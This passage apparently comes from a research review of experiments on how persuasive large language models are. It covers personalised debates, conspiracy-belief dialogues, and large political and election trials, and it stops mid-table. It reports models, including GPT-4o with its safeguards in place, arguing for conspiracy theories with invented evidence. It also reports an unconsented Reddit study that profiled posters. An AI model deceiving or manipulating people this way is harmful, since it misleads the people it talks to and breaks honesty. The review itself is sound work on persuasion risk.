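To measure persuasion, the researchers reversed the scale for everyone who had argued in favour, so that a higher score meant agreeing more with the opponent. The table compares each condition with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other.

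| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the form | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the form | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the form | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with the form clearly differed from an uninformed human.

### What 81% higher odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so an 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812. It doesn't mean that people had an 81% chance of being persuaded, or that 81% more people were persuaded.

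Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper with 820 participants, give enough detail to convert the odds into percentages. Averaged over the possible starting views, their model gives someone who debated a human a 25% chance of finishing on the opponent's side of neutral. The odds are 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.60, and converting back gives

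0.60 / (1 + 0.60) ≈ 38%.

So the share of people who end up on the opponent's side rises by 13 percentage points. The same odds ratio would raise a 1% chance to only 1.8% and a 90% chance to 94%.

Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a 64.4% success rate, which is the same result converted from odds to a probability (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). Suppose one person debates GPT-4, which has the form, and another person with the same starting view debates a human. If one of them finishes closer to their opponent's side than the other, about 64% of the time it will be the person who debated GPT-4. The figure leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale, and a persuader can come out ahead in this comparison while moving its listener very little.

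When GPT-4 had the form, people's answers on the five-point scale ended up an average of 0.36 points higher than after a debate with a human who didn't have it. The 13-point rise in the share on the opponent's side means that at least about 13% of people gave a higher answer than they would have given after debating a human. People can only raise their answers by whole points, so if GPT-4 drove nobody away, at most 36% did, which is still far from nearly everyone.

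The comparison with humans also makes GPT-4 look more persuasive than it was. People who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, perhaps because they had spent several minutes writing arguments for their own side. People who debated GPT-4 with the form moved 0.14 points toward it, which is 3.5 points on a 0–100 scale. More than half of the 0.36-point gap comes from people moving away from human opponents. The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, so it can't show how GPT-4 compares with no persuasion at all.

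The comparison between GPT-4 with and without the form is the one that bears on how alike people are. Its odds ratio is 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49, so the form raised the odds by 49%. The evidence is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04). That *p*-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 117%, so the form may have made almost no difference or more than doubled the odds.

### Strongly held views

Salvi and colleagues sorted their 30 questions into three groups by the strength of people's opinions on them. On the questions with the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with the form raised the odds by 64.2% compared with a human, but the result was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

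These results don't establish that strong views protected people. Each group contained only a third of the debates, and the interval for the strong-views group runs from −14.7% to +216.1%, which includes the overall figure of 81.2%. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which left out the human debaters who had the forms, the effect was significant in all three groups.

The grouping of questions by strength of opinion is also odd. The researchers based it on ratings from a separate panel of 60 people, with 20 rating each question. It put school uniforms among the questions with strong opinions, and abortion and the death penalty among those with weak ones. According to the earlier version of the paper, the grouping matched the participants' own strength of opinion very poorly.

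A more direct measure is whether each participant gave a different answer after the debate, in either direction. People who started at 1 or 5 changed their answers about as often as those who started at neutral, and those who started at 2 or 4 changed theirs more often. Answers changed much less on questions that the panel had said they knew a lot about. This suggests that familiar arguments have less effect, but the measure can't show who was persuaded, because it also counts people who moved away from their opponent's position.

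Personal traits predicted very little. The researchers estimated 25 differences between demographic groups, and only one was significant at the 5% level: Republicans were more open to their opponents' arguments than Democrats were. About one such result would be expected by chance alone.

### Why knowing the listener is a test

Suppose there are two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about fairness. The cost argument moves half of a population 10 points and the other half not at all, and the fairness argument does the reverse. A persuader who can make only one argument will move listeners 5 points on average if it knows nothing about them, and 10 if it always knows which kind of person it is talking to.

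If there were a hundred kinds of people, each responding to a different argument, a persuader who didn't know the listener's kind would achieve only a hundredth of what one who did could. A large benefit from personalisation would therefore suggest that people have different weaknesses.

A small benefit doesn't show that people are alike, because the persuader may simply have the wrong facts. If its facts identify the right argument with probability *q*, then it moves people by 10*q* points on average, compared with 5 for guessing. The proportional gain is

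(10*q* − 5) / 5 = 2*q* − 1.

When *q* is 0.55, the gain is only 10%, even though perfect knowledge would double the effect. Age and employment status may be very weak predictors of whether someone cares more about cost or fairness.

In the debate experiment, the human persuaders probably used good facts badly. Those who saw the form did no better than those who didn't, but GPT-4 apparently got some use out of the same facts. If Salvi and colleagues had tested only humans, they might have concluded that the facts were worthless. The humans had no extra time to study the form and had to plan their arguments while the clock was running.

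Finally, a persuader with enough space can make both arguments. In the example, a message covering cost and fairness would move everyone 10 points, provided that neither argument weakened the other. Personalisation would then add nothing, even though no single argument worked on more than half of the people. The message would be a fixed shared exploit made up of several narrower ones.

Some people may also be easier to persuade than others, whatever the argument. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians discuss a topic with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. People who trusted AI more, or were more agreeable and extraverted, tended to report that the chatbot had changed their opinions more. The title is too strong, because the study relied on people's own reports of opinion change and had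 no comparison group without persuasive conversations. But if some people really are easier to persuade, knowing who they are would help a chatbot choose whom to talk to without helping it choose what to say.

### Larger trials, smaller gains

Later experiments found much less benefit from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three methods in its trials with nearly 77,000 UK adults. In the simplest, researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with such explanations and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, another model used all of this information to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

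Without personalisation, the models moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any trial added more than 1 point. In the two-argument example, a proportional gain of 0.43/8.5, or 5%, corresponds to a *q* of about 0.525. The result is therefore consistent with people being much alike, but also with people differing sharply and the facts about them helping the model choose the right argument only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

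The second explanation is less convincing here than it would be for age and gender alone, because a person's account of their view should be a good guide to which arguments might change it. But participants typed several replies to the model, so even a model without the facts could learn what they thought.

This may be partly why the debate experiment found a larger benefit. GPT-4 without the form moved people slightly away from its side on average, and with the form it moved them 3.5 points toward it on a 0–100 scale. The form therefore added at least 3.5 points, about eight times as much as personalisation added in the UK trials. The debate itself revealed little about GPT-4's opponents, because they were arguing for an assigned side, not necessarily for what they believed, so the form was GPT-4's only real source of information about them.

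Chance is another likely reason. With 150 debates in each condition, an estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance, so significant results from small experiments tend to be exaggerated. The UK trials measured the benefit far more precisely, and their estimate deserves more weight for ordinary conversations about politics.

### Tailored messages that made the same arguments

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared personalisation with conversation in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or for a predetermined or randomly chosen side if the person was neutral. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to their demographic details and opinions. Two more groups had six-turn conversations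 with GPT-4. It argued directly with one group, and asked the other questions and encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects, although Argyle and colleagues had expected the generic message to do worst and the question-based conversation to do best. The question-based conversation was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The successful methods moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Among groups of people who had started with similar views, some moved more than others, but no method did significantly better than the rest in any group.

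In these experiments, the generic condition comes closest to testing a fixed input. GPT-4 wrote a new message for each person but had no information about them, so differences in wording did not depend on the reader. These messages were as persuasive as conversations in which GPT-4 knew the person's background and could respond to what they typed. That result counts against the idea that persuasion must be tailored to each person.

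There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed a 1-point benefit, which would increase the whole effect of 2.5 to 4 points by a quarter or more. Second, the tailored messages made largely the same arguments as the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the core argument of every message, and the summaries from the different conditions overlapped heavily. This suited the researchers, who wanted to change the presentation without changing the content, but it means that GPT-4 hardly used the facts about each person to choose different arguments, as a persuader looking for individual exploits would have to.

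In the UK trials, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. Adapting to the listener could explain conversation's advantage, but conversations also have room for more arguments.

According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, Hackenburg and Margetts had also found that political messages tailored with up to nine personal facts did no better on average than a well-written generic one. The survey points out that a persuader with extra facts can do anything a persuader without them can, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalisation work and how much they help.

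### Tailoring to what people fear

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of facts about the listener. In the study, 813 people in China talked about genetically modified food with a chatbot built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Each chatbot was given the person's demographic details, how risky the person thought the food was, both, or neither.

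Attitudes became more favourable in all four groups, by 0.85 points on average on a seven-point scale. Neither kind of information helped significantly on its own. Together, they added 0.19 points to the improvement (*p* = 0.03), or about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. When Xi and colleagues then split the participants by how worried they were about the risks, the combination added a significant 0.26 points among the 257 who were less worried and a non-significant 0.16 points among the 556 who were more worried.

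Xi and colleagues conclude that personalisation works mainly on people who see less risk, but their figures don't establish this. The gap between the two groups is only 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily have arisen by chance, and the benefit may have been the same for everyone. The overall benefit is also uncertain, since it was the only one of three comparisons to reach significance.

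All four versions of the chatbot, including the one without personal facts, had each person's main concern about genetically modified food, because everyone began the conversation by stating it. If the extra facts did help, the chatbot may have used them to answer people's real concerns, which is not an exploit. Xi and colleagues note that scientific evidence supports the safety of these foods, so a worried person may have received a good answer.

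### An experiment on people who hadn't agreed to it

The participants in all these studies knew they were taking part in research. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an unpublished study approved by the University of Zurich's ethics committee, describes an experiment on people who did not know they were being studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI to write replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can mark a reply they find convincing with a "delta".

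The researchers didn't ask the posters for consent or tell them that an AI had written the replies, and they planned to inform the community only afterwards. They also had a language model guess some posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before posting it, but experimenting on the posters and profiling some of them without consent was still a serious breach of research ethics.

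Generic replies earned a delta 16.8% of the time, and replies personalised with the guessed traits earned one 18.0% of the time. The odds ratio is

(0.180 / 0.820) / (0.168 / 0.832) ≈ 1.09,

so the traits raised the odds by 9%, compared with 49% in the debates. The difference between the two experiments may be luck. The Reddit study had 478 usable posts across three conditions. If the conditions were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, which includes both no benefit and the benefit in the debates.

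Here too, the generic persuader already had the most useful information, because each poster had written out their opinion and their reasons for it. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas from earlier posters. Its replies succeeded only 9.0% of the time. Imitating what had persuaded other people apparently worked poorly, although the researchers also used different models in this condition, which might explain the result.

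More than four in five posters gave no delta to either the generic or the personalised replies, even though the forum is for people who say they are open to changing their minds. A delta can also mark a small change of view.

### Cheap facts and expensive ones

About 95% of the effect in the UK trials did not depend on personalisation, and in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a single generic message did as well as a tailored one. People respond to much the same arguments, at least on average, and knowing basic facts about them adds little. If everyone had a separate weakness that an AI could find from a short form, generic messages should have failed and personalised ones should have worked far better.

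These arguments moved people by only a few points on average, so the results don't show that they are strong shared exploits. They may not be exploits at all. GPT-4 moved people toward whichever side it was told to argue, so its success didn't depend on that side being right. But many political questions have good arguments on both sides, and someone who has heard mostly one side may have good reason to move a little toward the other.

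The experiments also don't rule out individual exploits that take more effort to find. No persuader in them knew its listener as well as Tuxedage knew SoundLogic after researching him for their AI-box game. Even on Reddit, where the researchers collected up to 100 posts and comments from each person, they reduced this material to five guessed traits before passing it to the models that wrote the replies. With the original posts and comments, a model might have identified what the person was proud of, whom they trusted and which arguments had changed their mind before.

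## The 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs

Two people can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. One may distrust the official account of the Kennedy assassination because of the path of a bullet, and another because of who gained from Kennedy's death. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that standard rebuttals fail because they don't address the evidence each believer relies on. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each participant's reasons and asked it to rebut them.

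### How the experiment worked

American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. The average rating was about 84 in the first of their two experiments and 81 in the second.

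A random 60% of participants then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Each drop was about 20% of the starting level. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. About a third had dropped out by two months, at nearly the same rate in the treatment and control groups.

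In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued a warning about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 people, rather than the 2,190 given in the original abstract, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore looks secure, though the original figures for smaller groups may be slightly off.

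### How many people changed their minds

In the first experiment, 27.4% of people who discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation therefore moved between 25% and 27.4% of people below the midpoint. The exact figure depends on how many people, if any, it kept from dropping the belief when they otherwise would have. Nearly three-quarters of those who had the conversation still leaned toward their theory afterwards.

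The people who crossed the midpoint probably account for much of the treated group's average drop in belief of about 18 points. If they had started at the group's average of 84, each of them lost at least 34 points, and together they contributed at least 9 of the 18. The others then lost at most about 12 points on average. But if many of those who crossed had started at 55 or 60, the drop was spread more evenly.

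The paper doesn't report how many people's beliefs barely changed. The best indication comes from a public website where the researchers let anyone argue with the same kind of chatbot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61% of the visitors who finished were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% gave the same rating, and 17% were more certain. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of visitors, was 100 before and 100 after.

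These visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats, some were probably joking, and there was no control group. Another 6% rated their theory at 0 both times, so they had no belief to lose. Of the rest, about 65% (61/94) became less certain, though some of those changes may be noise, and about a third didn't become less certain.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that their results cast doubt on the theory that people hold conspiracy beliefs to satisfy psychological needs. The psychologist Robbie Sutton disagrees in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, comparing a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. He thinks the longings that led people to these beliefs remain after the conversation. Both sides could be right about different people, because an average fall of 20% could include many believers whom evidence doesn't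 persuade.

### Which people moved further

The researchers tested many traits that might predict the size of the fall. The table gives the ones that matter most here.

| Trait | Relation to the fall in belief | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in generative AI | Larger among people with more trust | Yes |
| Trust in institutions | Larger among people with more trust | Yes |
| Importance of the theory to the person | Smaller when it mattered more | Yes (*p* = 0.025) |
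| Initial strength of belief | Varied, but not steadily up or down | Yes, but slight (*p* = 0.022) |
| General conspiracy-mindedness | No clear relation | No (*p* = 0.11) |

Even the reliable differences in the effect were modest. Allowing the effect to vary with how important the theory was to people, or with how strongly they first believed it, explained only 0.2 or 0.3% more of the variation in their final ratings. Among people who called their theory extremely important, belief still fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4). Among those who endorsed almost every conspiracy theory on a list of 15, it fell by 9.1. The effect didn't differ significantly between types of theory.

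The researchers also used a machine-learning method to predict the effect for people with each combination of traits. The predicted falls in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, so no type of person seemed to be immune or to believe more strongly afterwards. This result closely resembles Coppock's persuasion in parallel and, like it, describes groups rather than individuals.

### Did people respond to the evidence?

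The model received the same instructions in every conversation, except for the person's theory, reasons and rating. The experiment therefore tested a single procedure that produced different content for each person, which makes the procedure a candidate for an adaptive shared exploit.

But many participants weren't persuaded, and many of those who were seem to have had good reason to change their minds. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims by the model true and one misleading. By GPT-4's classification, 83% of the conversations made extensive use of evidence for alternative explanations, and emotional tactics were less common. Nobody systematically checked those classifications against human judgments. The effect also lasted, unlike SoundLogic's change of mind in the AI-box game.

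Belief in the most implausible theories fell the most, by about 16 points. It didn't fall significantly among the 1.2% of people who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. This looks like a sign of reasoning, since a psychological trick should work as well against a true belief as against a false one. But GPT-4 had been trained on accounts of MK Ultra and may have conceded that it happened. To test whether people can resist bad arguments, researchers need to have the AI make them.

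Several follow-ups tried to identify which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people and found that the effect also survived when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed on health topics despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. These last two studies suggest that the effect doesn't depend on people being in awe of AI.

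The effect also appears with another model and with strongly held beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a study of 1,224 people and reduced beliefs that have deep ties to religious and ethnic identity.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) bears on whether the chatbot has to adapt to the person. It describes experiments carried out within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 472 people in the first experiment and all 1,042 in the second suspected a conspiracy. Belief fell further among people who discussed their suspicions with an AI than among those who read a fact sheet or chatted about an unrelated topic. The fact sheet contained 15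 pieces of information with citations, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

The adaptive chatbot was more persuasive than the fixed fact sheet. But in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a generic message about immigration or schools did as well as a conversation. Perhaps most people weigh the same few considerations about immigration, while each believer in a conspiracy relies on different clues. The chatbot's advantage might also have come from the length of the conversation, which lasted at least five rounds, or from asking people to examine their own reasoning. A fair test of adaptation would compare the chatbot's conversation with an equally long one that answered somebody else's evidence.

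### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

In the 2024 experiment, the AI nearly always argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

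The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on average when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

Similar averages hid different patterns. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in its direction, but only 7% did when it argued for the theory. This puts a limit on how far everyone else moved:

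- Against the theory, the 16% contributed at least 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 of the 12.1 points, so the other 84% moved by at most 6.8 points on average.
- For the theory, the 7% contributed at least 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 of the 13.6 points, so the other 93% could have moved by as much as 11.6 points on average.

About one person in six therefore accounted for at least half of the average effect of the case against a theory. The case for a theory may have worked more evenly, by persuading many people that the theory might have some truth to it. A few people became much more convinced than that. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

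This meets the definition of an exploit, because the AI moved people toward the view it argued for whether or not that view was true. But it used what looked like evidence, and hearing of an incriminating document is some reason to become suspicious, even if the document doesn't exist. The weakness is that people can't check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation, so they rely on a source that sounds well informed. Like the investors who trusted a generous partner, they were following a habit that usually serves people well.

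In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but its case for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of the ordinary version without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The method therefore relies partly on reasoning and partly on exploiting people's weaknesses, since it works better when the facts support it but still works when they don't.

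The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points on average. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

People were also less willing to act on a false belief than to adopt it. In the same experiment, the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the models argued for a theory, none of them significantly increased that share, even though three had raised belief considerably. A persuader may therefore need to do more than change people's beliefs to get them to act.

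The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the lies, and belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This could mean that people respond to better evidence, or that they move toward whoever spoke last. Participants also knew that the first chatbot had misled them, which gave the second an advantage. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't wait two months to see whether the false beliefs would last as the true ones had.

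Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to move in either direction. For each person, they predicted the gap between her belief in a theory after hearing the case for it and her belief after hearing the case against it. The gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, as in the 2024 experiment, which is notable because few moderators replicate. People who used AI often were harder to move. Politics, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference.

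### A warning about bias

The link between trust in AI and persuasion doesn't prove that trust made people easier to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this more directly in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* by giving some people a reason to distrust the AI.

The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, a randomly chosen quarter saw a blank screen, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. For half of these people, the warning also described political donations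 and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86. The warning therefore removed

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the change, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. The milder partisan warning removed 23%. These percentages may be too low, because everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about their belief, and some people would probably have given a lower second rating anyway. If 0.2 points of the fall had nothing to do with persuasion, the strongest warning removed 0.34/1.00, or 34%, of the real effect.

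The warning also stopped some people from changing their minds completely. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who got no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest warning. Even without a warning, about two-thirds of these people did not fully change their minds.

Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. The warning, a paragraph of text and a photograph, weakened the chatbot's influence, so that influence depends partly on what people think of the chatbot. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, doesn't weaken when people know about it.

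The effect depends only partly on trust, though, since about 70% of it survived the warning. General trust in AI fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the warning may have worked by raising a specific suspicion that ChatGPT was biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no reliable sign that the warning worked better on members of either party, on strong partisans or on people who already distrusted AI, but their groups were too small to rule out such differences.

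People may also trust a chatbot that is misleading them. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more when the AI had argued for the conspiracy.

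## The large trials of 2025 and 2026

The debate and conspiracy experiments each involved a few hundred or a few thousand people, and most tested a single AI model. Researchers have since run larger trials that compare many models, issues and methods. These trials can't show how far any one person moved either, but they show whether one approach works across different issues, countries and kinds of people. Some of their results also put an upper limit on how many people it could have moved.

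### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also gave the most precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random for each conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two turns and still be paid.

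Four of the most advanced models moved people by 8.6 to 11.8 points on average. The lowest and highest results came from two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial phase. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only about 1.6 points. So persuasiveness rose slowly with model size, and there is no sign in the trend of a level of ability at which people stop resisting, though the trend can't rule out such a level among far more capable models.

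Two strategies borrowed from psychology were less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. They were moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. The best strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

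The researchers also partly tested an idea from the choice games, that a persuader could train on records of how people respond. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a person's belief would move. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would move the person's belief furthest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of weaker, openly available models, but only about 0.6 points for advanced commercial ones. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

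If people had a large hidden weakness visible in records of ordinary conversations, these methods should have gained more from it. But the second model could choose only among replies a chatbot would have written anyway, so it was unlikely to find an approach nobody had tried.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied preferences between candidates, which people usually hold more firmly than views on policy. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The voters rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much preferences differed afterwards between voters who talked to one candidate's chatbot and voters who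 talked to the other's.

| Election | People | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard version of the chatbot, which only some participants used. All three gaps are between people whom chatbots pulled in opposite directions. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland.

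David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations took about six minutes on average and were perhaps three to four times as effective as a standard political advertisement. Few people changed their vote, though. After the American conversations, the share intending to vote for Harris rose 2.1 percentage points among people whose chatbot supported her, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose 1.4 points among those whose chatbot supported him.

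The American results also limit how many people could have moved a long way. A person's first rating and the side the chatbot took together account for 93.8% of the variation in second ratings. What remains has a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of people who finished 40 or more points from the rating those two facts predict is at most

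(10.6 / 40)² ≈ 7%.

In Canada, where the remaining standard deviation is about 17 points, the limit is about 18%. So in both countries, only a minority of people had large changes in preference, and some of those changes may have been unrelated to the chatbot.

The topic mattered much more than the country. Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without extreme views, chatbots arguing for and against the measure left people 22.7 points apart, nearly eight times the gap produced by the Harris and Trump chatbots. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward the measure, while strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from it. The two American experiments most likely differed because voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris and much less about psychedelics. If so, the same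 person may be easy to persuade on one question and almost impossible to persuade on another, depending largely on what they already know about each.

Lin and colleagues also searched for kinds of people who were easier to persuade, using a machine-learning method called a causal forest. It builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people by a trait, such as age or income, choosing the split that makes the effects in the two groups differ most. The researchers then estimated the effects in a separate set of participants to guard against patterns that exist only in the data used to build the trees.

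The forest used 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland. The most important was trust in AI in Canada, where people with more trust moved further, and age in Poland, where older people moved less. Trust in AI is the more believable of the two, because the same pattern appeared in the conspiracy experiments. But these searches were exploratory, and a forest ranks some trait first even when everyone responds identically. Lin and colleagues counted a trait as important if it scored above the average for all traits, and some traits will nearly always do that.

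### How many people changed sides

In most persuasion trials, some participants agree with the persuader from the start, which makes it hard to tell how many people the persuader won over. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) largely avoided this problem in the second of its two experiments.

Together, the experiments tested seven models on 19,145 people. The chatbots discussed a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college fees for immigrants living in the US illegally. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for them. Chatbots that argued against the minimum wage increase lowered support for it by 13.6 points, compared with the 5.9 points that Chen and colleagues estimate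 for a campaign advertisement. The chatbots had far more time to make their case. Conversations typically lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote about 600 words.

In the second experiment, 6,157 people first had to say whether they were for or against a policy, and the chatbot then argued for the other side. Few would have changed sides without persuasion, so the average effect should be close to the share of people the chatbot won over. The effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The largest effect for any model and direction was 26.2 points, when Claude argued for the policies. Roughly three-quarters of the opponents who talked to Claude still didn't support the policy afterwards.

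All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the policies than against them. The case in favour may have been stronger, or opponents of these policies may be easier to persuade than supporters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each person's existing view determined which side the chatbot took.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

As recently as May 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of older models and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies, and most of the human persuaders were not experts.

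Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to give human persuaders every advantage. The 6,923 people being persuaded had text conversations with a human or an AI without being told which. Three of the four studies dealt with ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included winners of a three-week online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policy positions, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively, and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with a neutral chat.

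| Persuader | Number | Effect in points |
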